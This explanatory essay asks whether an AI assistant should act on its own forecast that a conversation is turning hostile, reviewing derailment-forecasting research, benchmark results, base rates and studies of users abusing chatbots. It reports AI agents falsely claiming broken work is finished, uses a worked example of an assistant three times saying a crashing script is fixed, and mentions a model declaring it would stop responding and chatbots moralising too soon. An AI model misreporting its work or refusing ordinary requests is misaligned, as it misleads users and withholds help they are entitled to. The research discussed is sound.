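# Should an AI assistant act on its own prediction that a conversation is turning hostile?

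## What does it mean to act on a forecast of hostility?

Conversational forecasting means predicting how a conversation will turn out while it is still going on. Most of the research is about predicting personal attacks. Zhang, Chang and colleagues introduced the task in *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018), aiming to spot trouble while someone could still save the conversation. They studied 1,270 discussions between Wikipedia editors, matching those that began politely and ended in an attack with others from the same page that stayed civil, and compared the first comment and reply. Discussions that opened with a blunt question or direct talk about "you" ended in an attack more often than those that opened with hedges ("it seems", "I don't think").

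*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 systems and found that the best forecasters are now language models. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are also built on language models, so an assistant could run this kind of forecast on its own conversations. Unlike the Wikipedia forecaster, which took no part in the conversations it assessed, the assistant writes every second message, so its next message will help determine whether the forecast comes true.

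Hostility means insults, threats or personal attacks. It doesn't include disagreement, complaints, bluntness or swearing at a problem. This distinction matters because people often correct assistants. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 sessions with coding agents (assistants that edit files and run commands themselves), cites a finding that users push back against the agent's output in 41% of turns. If pushback counted as hostility, nearly every working programmer would be classed as hostile. Derailment is when a conversation that has been civil turns into personal attacks.

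### Detecting, forecasting, acting

Detection concerns a message that already exists. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code. Developers found a component that scans what users type for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*. It works by simple word matching. Alex Kim, a developer who analysed the leak, told the magazine that the signal doesn't affect the model's replies and only shows the company whether frustration rises or falls between releases. So the component detects frustration, more than hostility, without predicting it or responding to it.

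A forecast concerns a message that nobody has written yet. After each new message *t* the forecaster produces a probability:

p(t) = P(derailment | all messages up to *t*)

The predicted probability that a conversation will turn hostile changes as the conversation goes on. It might be 10% after the greeting, rise to 45% after a sharp remark and fall to 15% after a joke.

The trigger is the decision to act on the estimated risk, p(t). The usual rule is to act as soon as p(t) exceeds a fixed threshold T. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) argues that this rule combines two tasks, estimating the risk and choosing what to do about it. The choice is itself hard because nobody knows how long the conversation will last. An attack may come in the next message, in ten messages or never, so after each message the forecaster must choose between acting on thin evidence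 and waiting and risking being too late.

Deferral means waiting despite a high forecast because the tension may pass by itself. Kim and colleagues built a version in which a language model writes ten possible next messages when the forecast crosses the threshold. The system then recomputes the forecast after each one. If at least eight of the ten bring the forecast back to the threshold or below, the system waits for the real message.

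Early steering is any change the assistant makes to what it says or does because of a forecast, before any hostility has occurred. An assistant that rereads the user's instructions after every failed attempt is just being careful, but if it rereads them only when the forecast is high, it is steering, even though the user might see exactly the same reply.

### Who is angry at whom

In the simplest case, one user grows angry at the assistant, which is then both the forecaster and the target, and quite often the cause. According to 葉 (2026), in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, the company Searchable examined millions of anonymous messages from US chatbot users and linked 52% of the abusive ones to ignored instructions, wrong answers or misunderstood requests. Another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture. These are the company's own figures, but academic work also suggests that anger can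 build during a session. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations from 2023, most of them from a site where people test and compare models. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, the share of messages that matched a list of insults, threats and swearing rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth. The list is crude and catches plenty of harmless swearing, so the rise is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

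Hostility can also arise between people in a group chat. For example, three colleagues are planning a product launch in a shared channel, where they have added an assistant to take notes and answer questions, and two of them begin to snipe at each other. Forecasting research developed around similar situations, in which people argue with each other. Tran and colleagues mention that forecasts have already been tried there as alerts that tell a moderator which discussion may be about to go wrong. The assistant in the channel did not start the quarrel and probably cannot remove its cause, and the others will read whatever it says to one person.

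In the last setting, the assistant helps draft a message to someone else. A user asks for help with an email to a landlord who has kept the deposit, and the email gets nastier with each revision. The user is friendly to the assistant. Any derailment would happen later and outside this conversation, between the user and the landlord, whose side the assistant has never heard, and the assistant may never learn how it ended. ConvoWizard, a research tool that Tran and colleagues describe, works on similar drafts in online discussions. It shows the writer how likely the discussion is to derail and whether the draft reply would raise or lower the tension. Noticing that the draft already calls the landlord a crook is detection, while predicting how the landlord will reply is a forecast.

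### Three failed fixes

For example, a user might ask for a script that adds up sales by month from a spreadsheet, and mention in the first message that its dates put the day before the month. The assistant's script crashes. Three times, the assistant offers a fix and says the problem is solved, and the script crashes again. The user then writes, "third time. did you even read what I sent?"

It is not unusual for AI agents to misreport their own work. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 41% of developers said they often met agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Tang and colleagues found an agent misreporting its own work in 23% of the 16,118 breakdowns they catalogued.

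The user's message is a blunt complaint, but it is not hostile. It does have some features that forecasters pick up, because it asks a direct question, aimed at "you", about the other party's competence. Kim and colleagues found that phrases such as "you don't even" were typical of replies that followed moments when their system did not predict that the tension would pass. Their data came from Reddit debates, and it is an open question whether such phrases are the same warning sign when a person types them to software.

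The conversation could continue like this. The assistant apologises at length, changes the same line for the fourth time and says the script is fixed, but it crashes. The user calls the assistant a useless piece of garbage, gets another apology, and sends two more messages of insults before closing the window.

Or the assistant rereads the first message, notices the remark about the dates, and sees that all its fixes had assumed the month came first. It says so in a sentence and changes the date format. The script runs, and the user writes "ok that works" and asks for a chart. Successful endings like this are common. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a language model gave 87.5% of the real coding sessions a score that counts as largely successful.

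The two conversations are word for word the same up to the user's complaint, so any forecaster has to give them the same probability of derailing at that point. A forecast of 40% means that about 40 out of 100 conversations that look like this one would derail, but the assistant can't tell from the text so far whether this is one of them.

### What the assistant could do

The possible steps run from light to heavy, roughly by how much each takes out of the user's hands.

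1. Carry on, answering as it would have without a forecast. Deferral belongs here.
2. Fix the underlying problem. In the example, that means rereading the first message and checking the script before calling it fixed.
3. Change its own tone silently, by dropping the cheerful opening, say, and keeping the reply short.
4. Ask a question or name the tension. The assistant could ask for the exact error text, or remark that three failed fixes must be frustrating.
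5. Suggest a pause or a rewording. This is slightly absurd for a broken script, but natural for the email to the landlord.
6. Hand over to a person or to another model.
7. Restrict or end the conversation.

Not every step is available in every setting. For example, the assistant can't repair a grudge between two colleagues the way it can repair its own script. Lighter steps, such as apologising to an annoyed user, can also go wrong. Zeng and colleagues found that 3.16% of assistant apologies came just before a message that their word list flagged as hostile, compared with 1.66% of other replies. This is a correlation, and hard problems produce both apologies and anger. Still, more than half of the genuine apologies they checked offered no fix, and they advise treating the urge to apologise as a cue to improve the answer.

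Current practice reserves the most severe responses, such as ending a conversation, for abuse that has already happened. Anthropic lets some Claude models end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts at redirection have failed, according to its *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025). The company's newer usage rule against cruelty to its models also does not cover ordinary frustration and criticism, according to Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026). Ending a conversation because of a forecast would depart from this practice.

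### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose an assistant holds 100 conversations. It runs a forecast on each and notes when it would trigger, but it changes nothing. (It has to hold back for the count to work. Once it steers, nobody can see how the conversation would have gone without the steering.) Ten of the 100 turn hostile. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| | Turned hostile | Stayed civil | Total |
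|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Did not trigger | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of conversations in this setting that turn hostile, is 10%. Recall, the share of those conversations in which the system triggered beforehand, is 70% (7 out of 10). A false alarm is a trigger in a conversation that would have stayed civil. The system raises 18 false alarms in 90 civil conversations, so the false positive rate is 20%. Precision, the share of triggers that were followed by hostility, is 28% (7 out of 25).

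The last two figures are easy to confuse. The false positive rate of 20% is the share of civil conversations that set off a trigger, not the share of triggers that are wrong. In this count, almost three in four triggers are wrong, because civil conversations outnumber hostile ones nine to one and even a modest error rate among them produces many false triggers.

Raising the threshold makes the system act less often. It might then catch 5 of the 10 hostile conversations and disturb 9 of the 90 civil ones. Precision rises to about 36% and recall falls to 50%. With the same forecaster, reducing false alarms this way means missing more derailments, so somebody has to decide how many missed derailments to accept for each false alarm avoided.

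The base rate, the share of conversations that derail, matters just as much, and it depends on the setting rather than the forecaster. Suppose recall stays at 70% and the false positive rate at 20%. If 50 of 100 conversations derail, as in the standard research tests, the system makes 35 correct triggers and 10 false ones, a precision of 78%. If only one of the 100 derails, it makes about 20 false triggers and at most one correct one.

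Real rates seem to lie nearer the low end. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial. Zeng and colleagues estimate, after correcting for detector errors, that 0.90% of user messages mistreat the assistant. They include attempts to bully a model into breaking its rules, and they warn against applying the figure outside their test site. Both figures are shares of messages, so the share of conversations affected is probably somewhat higher.

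### Why act early, and why not

The main argument for acting early is that an assistant that waits for proof can respond only after someone has made an attack, and once an insult has landed, more tend to follow. In Zeng and colleagues' data, the odds of a hostile message were about 27 times as high when the user's previous message had been hostile. Before the first insult, a small change may be enough to prevent it. The lightest steps also do very little harm if the forecast is wrong. The user with the broken script, for example, wanted the assistant to reread the first message anyway.

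Opponents can point to everyone in the "stayed civil" column. Early steering changes how the assistant treats those users because of hostility they were never going to show. Kim and colleagues warn that needless intervention can disrupt legitimate disagreement, suppress minority viewpoints and come across as intrusive. Much tension passes without help. Acting on a forecast can also make it come true. For example, a user who is merely annoyed may well become furious if the assistant suggests taking a break. Tran and colleagues recommend using forecasters alongside human supervision and not as fully autonomous systems, but an assistant in a private chat usually has no human supervisor to turn to.

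## How well can a model tell that a conversation will turn hostile?

Both arguments depend on how often the forecasts are right. The standard test uses public disputes between people, half of which end in a personal attack. The best model gets about 71% right, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### One message at a time

The forecaster updates its estimate of the probability of an attack after each message, without information about how many messages remain. In the tests, it never receives the final message, because any attack occurs there.

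Researchers know only how each conversation ended, so they have to reduce the series of forecasts to a single prediction. They usually count the system as having predicted derailment if the forecast exceeds a threshold even once. Suppose the threshold is 65% and the forecasts in a civil conversation are 15%, 40%, 72%, 35% and 20%. The conversation counts as a false alarm because of the third forecast, even though the next one fell back below the threshold. A system whose forecasts fluctuate therefore has more chances to raise a false alarm in a long conversation than in a short one. In a conversation that does derail, any forecast above the threshold before the attack counts as a hit, whether one message ahead or ten.

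### Where the conversations come from

Researchers mostly use two collections of conversations. To build the first, Zhang and colleagues started with roughly 50 million conversations from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. They used a program that scores how offensive a comment is to find candidates, then asked three crowdworkers to read each candidate. They labeled a conversation as derailing only if all three agreed that it ended in a personal attack, which happened for 14% of the candidates.

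They then paired each derailing conversation with the civil one closest in time from the same talk page. Without the pairing, a model could score well just by learning that conversations about politics and religion turn hostile more often than those about botany. *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) expanded the collection to 4,188 conversations and also matched the pairs on length.

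The same paper introduced a second collection, from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. A conversation counts as derailed if a moderator removed a comment for breaking the forum's rule against being rude or hostile to other users. Each derailed conversation is paired with a civil one from the replies to the same original post. The first version had 6,842 conversations, and Tran and colleagues extended it to 19,578.

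These labels record what particular people objected to in particular places. The Reddit rule covers rudeness, which is broader than personal attack, and moderators miss some violations. The Wikipedia labels are probably too narrow, since a subtle attack counts only if the program and all three readers catch it. In either collection, a conversation that someone abandons in disgust counts as civil. All the conversations are in English, and Kim and colleagues warn that models trained on them may learn one community's idea of tension.

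Another problem with the Reddit collection is that some of the apparent forecasting is detection of hostility that has already started. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, ran an automatic toxicity detector over the original version and found toxic language before the final message in 31.9% of the conversations, compared with 0.1% on Wikipedia.

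### From first impressions to CRAFT

The earliest forecasts used only the first comment and the reply to it. Zhang and colleagues found that blunt questions and talk about "you" pointed towards an attack, while thanks and greetings pointed away from one. Given two conversations, a simple statistical model using signs like these identified the one that would derail with 61.6% accuracy, or 64.9% with the toxicity scores added. Using only the editors' experience and anonymity gave 51.2% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

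Human volunteers did better. They judged 100 pairs of conversations from the first exchange alone, and the majority vote of three people was right 72% of the time. People often compare later models with this figure, but the comparison is unfair to the models because it is easier to pick which of two conversations will derail, knowing that exactly one will, than to judge whether a single conversation will.

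Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil's model, CRAFT, was the first to update its forecast with every comment while accounting for how the comments relate to each other. They first trained a neural network to write the next reply in a conversation, using a million unlabelled Wikipedia conversations, or over 600,000 from Reddit for the Reddit version. They then replaced the part that wrote replies with one that outputs a probability, and trained the result on the labelled conversations. Without the initial training on unlabelled conversations, the model did no better than guessing.

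CRAFT was right on 66.5% of the Wikipedia conversations and 63.4% of the Reddit ones. On Wikipedia, it first predicted an attack three comments ahead on average, which left at least three hours to intervene in more than half of the cases. The order of the comments made some difference. When the researchers shuffled the comments that led to a prediction, the model no longer predicted an attack about a fifth of the time. Its main weakness was false alarms, which it raised on 44.1% of the civil conversations on Wikipedia and 50.7% of those on Reddit.

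### Thirteen models on the same test

Later papers reported better models but tested them in different ways. Some assumed that the forecaster knew how long the conversation would be, and some didn't tune the threshold. Tran and colleagues therefore tested 13 models with the same procedure. The table shows seven of them on the larger Reddit collection, averaged over five training runs. BERT and DeBERTa are older language models that classify text but don't write it. The last four are small models similar to the ones behind today's assistants.

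| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Messages of warning | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 | +4.9 |
| BERT-base | 65.3% | 70.1% | 39.5% | 4.4 | +1.9 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 68.9% | 73.7% | 36.0% | 4.2 | +1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 73.2% | 33.2% | 4.0 | +1.7 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.5% | 78.4% | 37.5% | 4.1 | +2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 76.0% | 34.6% | 4.0 | +2.9 |
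| Gemma 2 9B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 | +1.8 |

The most accurate model, Gemma 2, caught about three in four derailments, usually around four messages ahead, but wrongly flagged about one in three civil conversations. CRAFT, an older model, caught more derailments, but the newer models are more accurate because they raise fewer false alarms.

If 1% of conversations turned hostile, Gemma 2 would raise about 45 false alarms for every correct one, assuming the same recall and false positive rate. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledged in 2019 that real use calls for a stricter threshold than a balanced test does.

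The balanced mix also distorts the probabilities themselves. If a forecast is accurate where half of the conversations derail, the odds need correcting for a setting with a different base rate *b*:

corrected odds = original odds × *b* / (1 − *b*)

A forecast of 65% corresponds to odds of 65 to 35, or about 1.86. With a base rate of 1%, the corrected odds are 1.86 × 1/99, or about 0.019, which is a probability of just under 2%. An assistant that relied on the original 65% would greatly overestimate the chance that a conversation will turn hostile.

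### Withdrawing a wrong forecast

Because one trigger settles the verdict, accuracy can't distinguish a model that changes its forecast when people calm down from one that sticks to its first alarm. Tran and colleagues designed the recovery score in the last column to measure this. They count the conversations in which a model triggered but had dropped back to the threshold or below by the last forecast. If the conversation stayed civil, the withdrawal was correct, and if it derailed, the withdrawal was a mistake. The score is the difference between the two, as a percentage of all test conversations:

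recovery = (correct withdrawals − mistaken withdrawals) / all conversations

Gemma 2 scores 1.8 points, because it withdrew false alarms in 8.4% of conversations and correct alarms in 6.6%. Civil conversations make up half of the test, so its false alarms amount to about 17% of all conversations, and it had withdrawn roughly half of them by the end. It had also withdrawn about one in six of its correct alarms. CRAFT has the highest score largely because it raises so many false alarms, which leaves it more to withdraw. The score is therefore a poor way to rank models whose false positive rates differ a lot.

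The recovery score shows how much a model relies on the course of the conversation. Tran and colleagues also ran Gemma 2 on only the latest message each time, with no history. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 68.7%, but the recovery score fell from +1.8 to −4.7. A model can therefore be nearly as accurate when it judges only how heated the latest message is, yet be wrong more often than right when it withdraws an alarm.

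### Why tense moments look worse than they are

The way researchers train these models encourages this. They usually give the model each conversation up to the last message before the attack, or before the end if it stayed civil. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard point out that this teaches the model to predict whether the *next* message will be an attack. In use, it has to predict whether *any* later message will be one.

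Suppose two people snap at each other in the fourth message of a conversation, apologise in the sixth and part on good terms in the eighth. The training example runs up to the seventh message, so it includes the apology, and it is labelled "civil". The model gets no "civil" example that stops at the fourth message, but it gets many conversations that stop at a heated moment just before an attack. When a new conversation becomes heated at the fourth message, this training favours predicting an attack.

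Tran and colleagues found signs of this overestimation when they tuned the thresholds. For the six best models, 28 of the 30 best thresholds were above 50%, and the average was 65%. Without tuning, Gemma 2's accuracy fell to 67.4%. Kim and colleagues found that in 55.3% of cases where the model predicted hostility, its estimate of the risk fell with the next message.

One remedy is to train on unfinished conversations too. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard did this with BERT by cutting each conversation off at several points near the end and labeling every piece with the final outcome. On Wikipedia, the warnings came earlier. The share of correct forecasts that arrived at the last possible moment fell from 17.5% to 7.5%, while accuracy dropped slightly. On Reddit, accuracy dropped to 56.5%, not far above chance. They attribute this to toxicity early in the Reddit conversations, since cutting a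 conversation into several pieces repeats that flaw in the training data.

A language model can also write possible continuations of the conversation, which then serve as the basis for the forecast. Kim and colleagues note that early experiments with this in 2025 made a single forecast just before the final comment, which requires knowing that the conversation is about to end. They tested the idea without that requirement, using the ten possible next messages that their deferral system writes at each tense moment. Averaging the ten resulting forecasts gave 70.2% accuracy and a majority vote gave 70.0%, compared with 70.9% for the same model without continuations. False alarms became slightly more common. The generated messages did help when the system used them only to decide whether to wait.

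### Arguments between programmers

In *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) report much better results on GitHub, where programmers discuss bugs and proposed changes to software. They collected 159 threads that had turned toxic after earlier signs of trouble and 207 that had stayed calm. They first prompted a language model to summarise how the participants were treating each other, leaving out the technical content, and then to estimate the probability of derailment from the summary alone.

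With Qwen 2.5 and a threshold of 0.3, this method caught 86.2% of the toxic threads and raised 8 false alarms in the 207 calm ones, a false positive rate of about 4%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.901. CRAFT's best F1 score on the same threads was 0.580. On 308 threads that other researchers had collected, the method's F1 score was 0.797, and its false positive rate works out to about 7%.

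The test was easier than the Reddit one in several ways, though. The model made only one forecast per thread, which in toxic threads came immediately before the first toxic comment. In a live conversation, a model would have to make a forecast after every comment without knowing which one comes last, and each forecast could be a false alarm. The 0.3 threshold was also the best of four that the researchers tried on the same threads, and raising it to 0.5 cut recall to 47.8%. They also mention that the model may have seen some of these public threads in training.

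Most importantly, they left out threads in which the toxicity came without visible warning. Of the 198 toxic threads they reviewed, 34 (about one in six) had no earlier warning sign that the readers could find, even though the readers already knew how the threads ended. No forecaster that relies on the text alone can be expected to catch many attacks like these.

In the study, the most common cause of toxicity was code or a tool that didn't work (23% of the toxic threads), which is also the problem facing the user with the broken script. Technical disagreement (20%) and misunderstandings (17%) came next. The earliest signs of trouble were mostly frustration and impatience, with few insults.

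### Moving to another community

An assistant's conversations cover far more than Wikipedia, Reddit debates and GitHub bug reports, so it matters whether a forecaster trained on one community works on another. Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (*Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, 2026) trained models on each of these three communities and tested them on the other two. Their GitHub collection had 202 derailed and 696 civil conversations.

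The researchers expected models to transfer better if they learned speech acts (what people do with their words, such as complaining, suggesting or apologising) as well as the words themselves. A large language model labelled each sentence in the training conversations from a set of 50 speech acts, according to how a listener would take it. For example, a listener may take "yeah, you're right" as a criticism in the middle of a quarrel. The forecaster then learned to predict these labels alongside derailment, so it didn't need the large model after training.

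Two of the study's measures gave very different results. One, the area under the precision-recall curve, needs no threshold and measures only whether derailing conversations tend to get higher scores than civil ones. The figures here are averages over training sets of different sizes. By this measure, some predictive ability transfers between platforms. A model trained on the text of Wikipedia conversations scored 41.6 on GitHub, where random ranking would score 23.3, and the best version with speech acts scored 56.6. Adding speech acts helped much less between Wikipedia and Reddit, and when the models were trained on nearly 12,000 Reddit conversations and tested on Reddit, the text-only model did slightly better.

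The other measure applies the threshold that worked best in the original community, and models often did poorly on it in a new one. The text-only model scored 49.1 when moved from Wikipedia to Reddit, slightly below the 50 expected from random guessing. No model scored above 36.2 when moved from GitHub to Reddit. A forecaster may therefore still be able to tell which of two conversations in a new setting is riskier, but be useless at deciding when to act. Choosing a threshold for a new setting requires labelled conversations from that setting.

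### Would a stronger model do better?

The language models in the 13-model benchmark date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 14 billion parameters, so they are small and old by current standards. *Can LLMs Be Efficient Predictors of Conversational Derailment?* (Olpadkar, Bajaj and Barrett, 2025) and *Zero-Shot Prediction of Conversational Derailment With Large Language Models* (Nonaka and Yoshida, 2025) instead test ready-made models by prompting them, without training them for the task. A search found no tests of the leading 2026 models. This may be partly for practical reasons. Imran and colleagues avoided commercial models because of their cost and because their results are harder to reproduce, and Yuan and colleagues consider large models too slow and expensive for moderating busy sites.

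More capable models might do better, particularly at detecting sarcasm and quiet frustration, which caused many of the misses on GitHub, though Phi-4 is 50% larger than Gemma 2 and no more accurate. Near-perfect forecasts seem unlikely, because some attacks come without warning and others depend on things that aren't in the text, such as what sort of day someone is having. Reducing false alarms looks more promising, since human volunteers in Kim and colleagues' experiment matched the best model's accuracy with less than half its false positive rate.

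## Do forecasts built on arguments between people carry over to conversations with an assistant?

The forecasters in these tests were trained on arguments between people. No one seems to have published a test of one on conversations between users and an assistant, so any answer has to rest on indirect evidence about how often users turn hostile, what sets them off and how assistants respond.

### How often users turn hostile

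Zeng and colleagues analyzed 777,453 conversations containing about 1.5 million user messages, written to 25 models between April and August 2023. They ran two detectors on every message. The first is a list of word patterns in eight categories, including insults, threats and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules). The second is OpenAI's moderation classifier, which detects whether a text is toxic but not whom it is aimed at.

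At least one detector flagged 4.96% of user messages, and 6.82% of conversations contained a flagged message. Most of these messages weren't attacks on the assistant. Many of the messages the moderation classifier flagged asked for toxic content, such as racist jokes. In a sample of messages that only the classifier had flagged for harassment or hate, 8.1% were aimed at the assistant.

The word list's insult patterns include "can't you read" and "you don't understand", which an annoyed user might type as a plain complaint. Zeng and colleagues therefore had a language model classify a sample of the flagged messages. The model counted a message as genuine only if the user was addressing the assistant in their own voice, which ruled out fiction and pasted text. The last column below is the product of the other two.

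| Category | Messages flagged | Flags judged genuine | Estimated real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | 0.79% | 11.5% | 0.09% |
| Insults | 0.086% | 30.0% | 0.03% |
| Threats | 0.023% | 49.3% | 0.01% |
| Aggressive demands | 0.45% | 16.5% | 0.07% |
| Jailbreaks | 0.43% | 82.4% | 0.35% |
| Pressure for sexual content | 0.45% | 73.1% | 0.33% |

Swearing, insults and threats make up about 0.13% of messages. Attacks that only the moderation classifier flagged add roughly 0.07%, for a total of about 0.2%, or one message in 500. Zeng and colleagues give a higher figure for all mistreatment, 0.90%, mainly because they include jailbreaks and sexual requests. These estimates come from small samples of fewer than 80 messages per category, and both detectors miss some cases.

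The rate per conversation differs from the rate per message. If 0.2% of 1.5 million messages are hostile, that is about 3,000 messages. Even if each one came from a different conversation, only 0.4% of conversations would contain one, which is less than half the 1% used earlier to show how false alarms far outnumber correct ones. The rate is probably higher in long conversations, where there are more chances for something to go wrong.

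In November 2026, news outlets reported that about a third of US chatbot users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot, which sounds much worse than the earlier figure. 葉 presents this as a survey result, but it comes from the Searchable analysis mentioned earlier, which used messages people sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. A Ukrainian report, 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026), puts the number of messages at eight million. The share is even higher in a survey that asked people about their own behavior. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports that most people surveyed by Tidio, which sells customer-service chatbots, said they had sworn at a chatbot at least once.

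A third of users is compatible with one message in 500. Suppose someone sends 200 messages in a year and each has a 0.2% chance of being hostile. The chance of at least one hostile message is then

1 − (1 − 0.002)^200 ≈ 33%

Real hostility comes in bursts, and Searchable also counted swearing, so the close match is partly luck. But a forecaster predicts one conversation at a time, and most conversations stay civil even if many users eventually lose their temper.

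### When it appears

Jailbreaks and demands are most common in first messages. Zeng and colleagues' word list flagged them, together with a few false claims of authority, in 1.14% of first messages, 0.53% of second messages and 0.74% of twelfth messages. Many users prepare such a message before the conversation starts, so there is no earlier exchange to base a forecast on. These messages are also attempts to misuse the model, and the people writing them may not be angry.

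Swearing, insults and threats build up instead, rising from 0.53% to 1.25%, as described earlier. Those figures follow the same long conversations throughout, so the rise can't come from calmer users leaving early. A forecaster could use this kind of buildup to predict hostility. However, most of the flags are for swearing, so some of the rise may be people swearing about a problem they can't fix.

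The rates also vary widely between models. The moderation classifier flagged harassment in 0.54% of conversations with an early version of Claude, compared with 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model. Zeng and colleagues found that much of the difference was present in the first message, before the model replied, and concluded that some models attract more hostile users. A base rate measured on one assistant could therefore be badly wrong for another, even if the two behave the same way.

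### What changes when one side is an assistant

Two Wikipedia editors in a dispute usually want different things, whereas a user and an assistant are normally working toward the same goal, a working answer, and trouble starts when the assistant doesn't provide it. *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering* (Martinez Montes and Khojah, 2025) surveyed 62 software engineers and found that the main cause of frustration was an incorrect or unhelpful answer. The best predictor of anger may therefore be whether the script ran, and a coding assistant often receives an error message when it didn't. Forecasters trained on Wikipedia and Reddit had no comparable signal in their training data.

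The assistant also writes half of the conversation, so a forecaster trained on its logs learns partly how people react to one particular model. Apologies show how this can mislead. Within conversations, Zeng and colleagues found that an apology raised the odds of a hostile next message by 56%, after adjusting for refusals, message length and other factors. The figure fell to 25% once they also accounted for whether the user was already hostile. But when they compared models, those that apologised more received less hostility after their replies. The researchers suspect that well-trained models both apologise more and frustrate people less. A forecaster trained on several models' logs could easily misjudge the effect of apologies, and any forecaster might need retraining when the assistant changes.

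A chatbot user can also leave much more easily than an editor in a dispute, who may lose the edit by walking away. The user can close the window and try a competitor. Good forecasters give four messages of warning on Reddit, but the conversations in Zeng and colleagues' data average fewer than two user messages, so that warning period would often be longer than the whole conversation. Users can also be frustrated without showing it. Martinez Montes and Khojah's engineers mostly carried on with the task, and some blamed themselves for not writing a better prompt. A hostility forecaster would correctly give no warning about these people, even though the assistant is failing them.

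Finally, swearing at a tool may not hurt anyone. If so, missing a derailment does less harm than it would on Wikipedia, where insults hurt other people, and the case for stepping in is weaker. Searchable's chief executive, Chris Donnelly, argues that contempt for chatbots can affect how people treat each other, but 葉's report gives no evidence for this. Searchable found that users who insulted the chatbot got their problem solved in 24% of cases, compared with 35% for other users. That could mean that insults don't help, or that people swear more at hard problems.

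### Does the assistant join in?

Arguments between people escalate partly because people tend to answer rudeness with rudeness. An assistant has less reason to do the same because it has no reputation to defend. But language models learn from human writing, including quarrels.

Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) tested this in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, using transcripts of five filmed arguments over parking spaces. At each turn, they gave ChatGPT 4.0 everything said so far and asked for a particular speaker's most plausible response. They scored each reply by counting insulting phrases and words, with extra points for "you" and for length, so "idiot" alone scores about three points.

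ChatGPT's lines were less rude than the human ones overall, but they became ruder as the arguments went on, by about one point every 15 turns. Some were plain insults, and one was a threat to scratch the other driver's car. Sarcasm and other indirect digs appeared in 27% of ChatGPT's turns and 9% of the human ones.

This doesn't show that an assistant will insult a user who insults it. ChatGPT was writing lines for an angry stranger in a car park, where a gracious reply would often have been unrealistic, and nobody was attacking the assistant itself. The model is also old. Tantucci and Culpeper cite a 2025 experiment by Quan and Chen that is closer to ordinary use, in which ChatGPT became less engaged when prompts were rude but wasn't clearly rude itself.

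The parking study is more useful as a warning about simulated replies, which Kim and colleagues' system uses to decide whether to wait. In one dispute, a woman joined in by saying "Excuse me" and politely asking someone to move. In ChatGPT's simulated reply, she told him to get a grip. A system that relies on such simulations might predict hostility from someone who is about to be polite, or miss it in someone who is about to lose their temper.

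Some models produce emotional outbursts in their own replies. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models a mix of unsolvable number puzzles and ordinary questions, then rejected every answer. Another model rated the replies for frustration from 0 to 10. With eight rounds of an unsolvable puzzle, over 70% of conversations with Google's Gemma 27B reached a score of at least 5. Gemini models also showed raised frustration levels, while every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families stayed below 1%. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 in the first reply to 5.5 in the eighth.

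In most of these outbursts, the model criticized itself, as in "I am clearly failing spectacularly", and not the user. In one exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash said it would stop responding to messages that contained only the word "wrong". Further training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies cut Gemma's high-frustration replies from 35% to 0.3%. But when the researchers started a reply in a highly distressed tone, the retrained model's continuation still scored 5 or more 38% of the time.

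Like the researchers, the user with the broken script keeps rejecting failed answers. A reply full of self-reproach wouldn't fix the dates and could make the user angrier, although Soligo and colleagues didn't test how real users react. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes other ways an assistant can make things worse. In simulated conversations on sensitive topics, chatbots that missed a gradual change in the user's attitude either repeated themselves or started moralising too soon.

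An assistant is more likely to contribute to a quarrel with a useless apology, a repeated answer or a lecture than with an insult. The human disputes used to train forecasters contain plenty of insults, but probably few polite replies that keep failing to solve the problem.

### Frustration without rude words

A voice assistant could in principle use the user's tone as well as their words. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) produced spoken versions of 353 tasks, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or mildly frustrated synthetic voice. They asked eight models to solve each task and, separately, to label the tone of voice.

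When the wording was neutral, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the clips with a frustrated voice as frustrated. Human listeners classified short excerpts correctly 65.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of the eight models recognised strong acted anger in at least 73% of clips, so the difficulty is with milder frustration.

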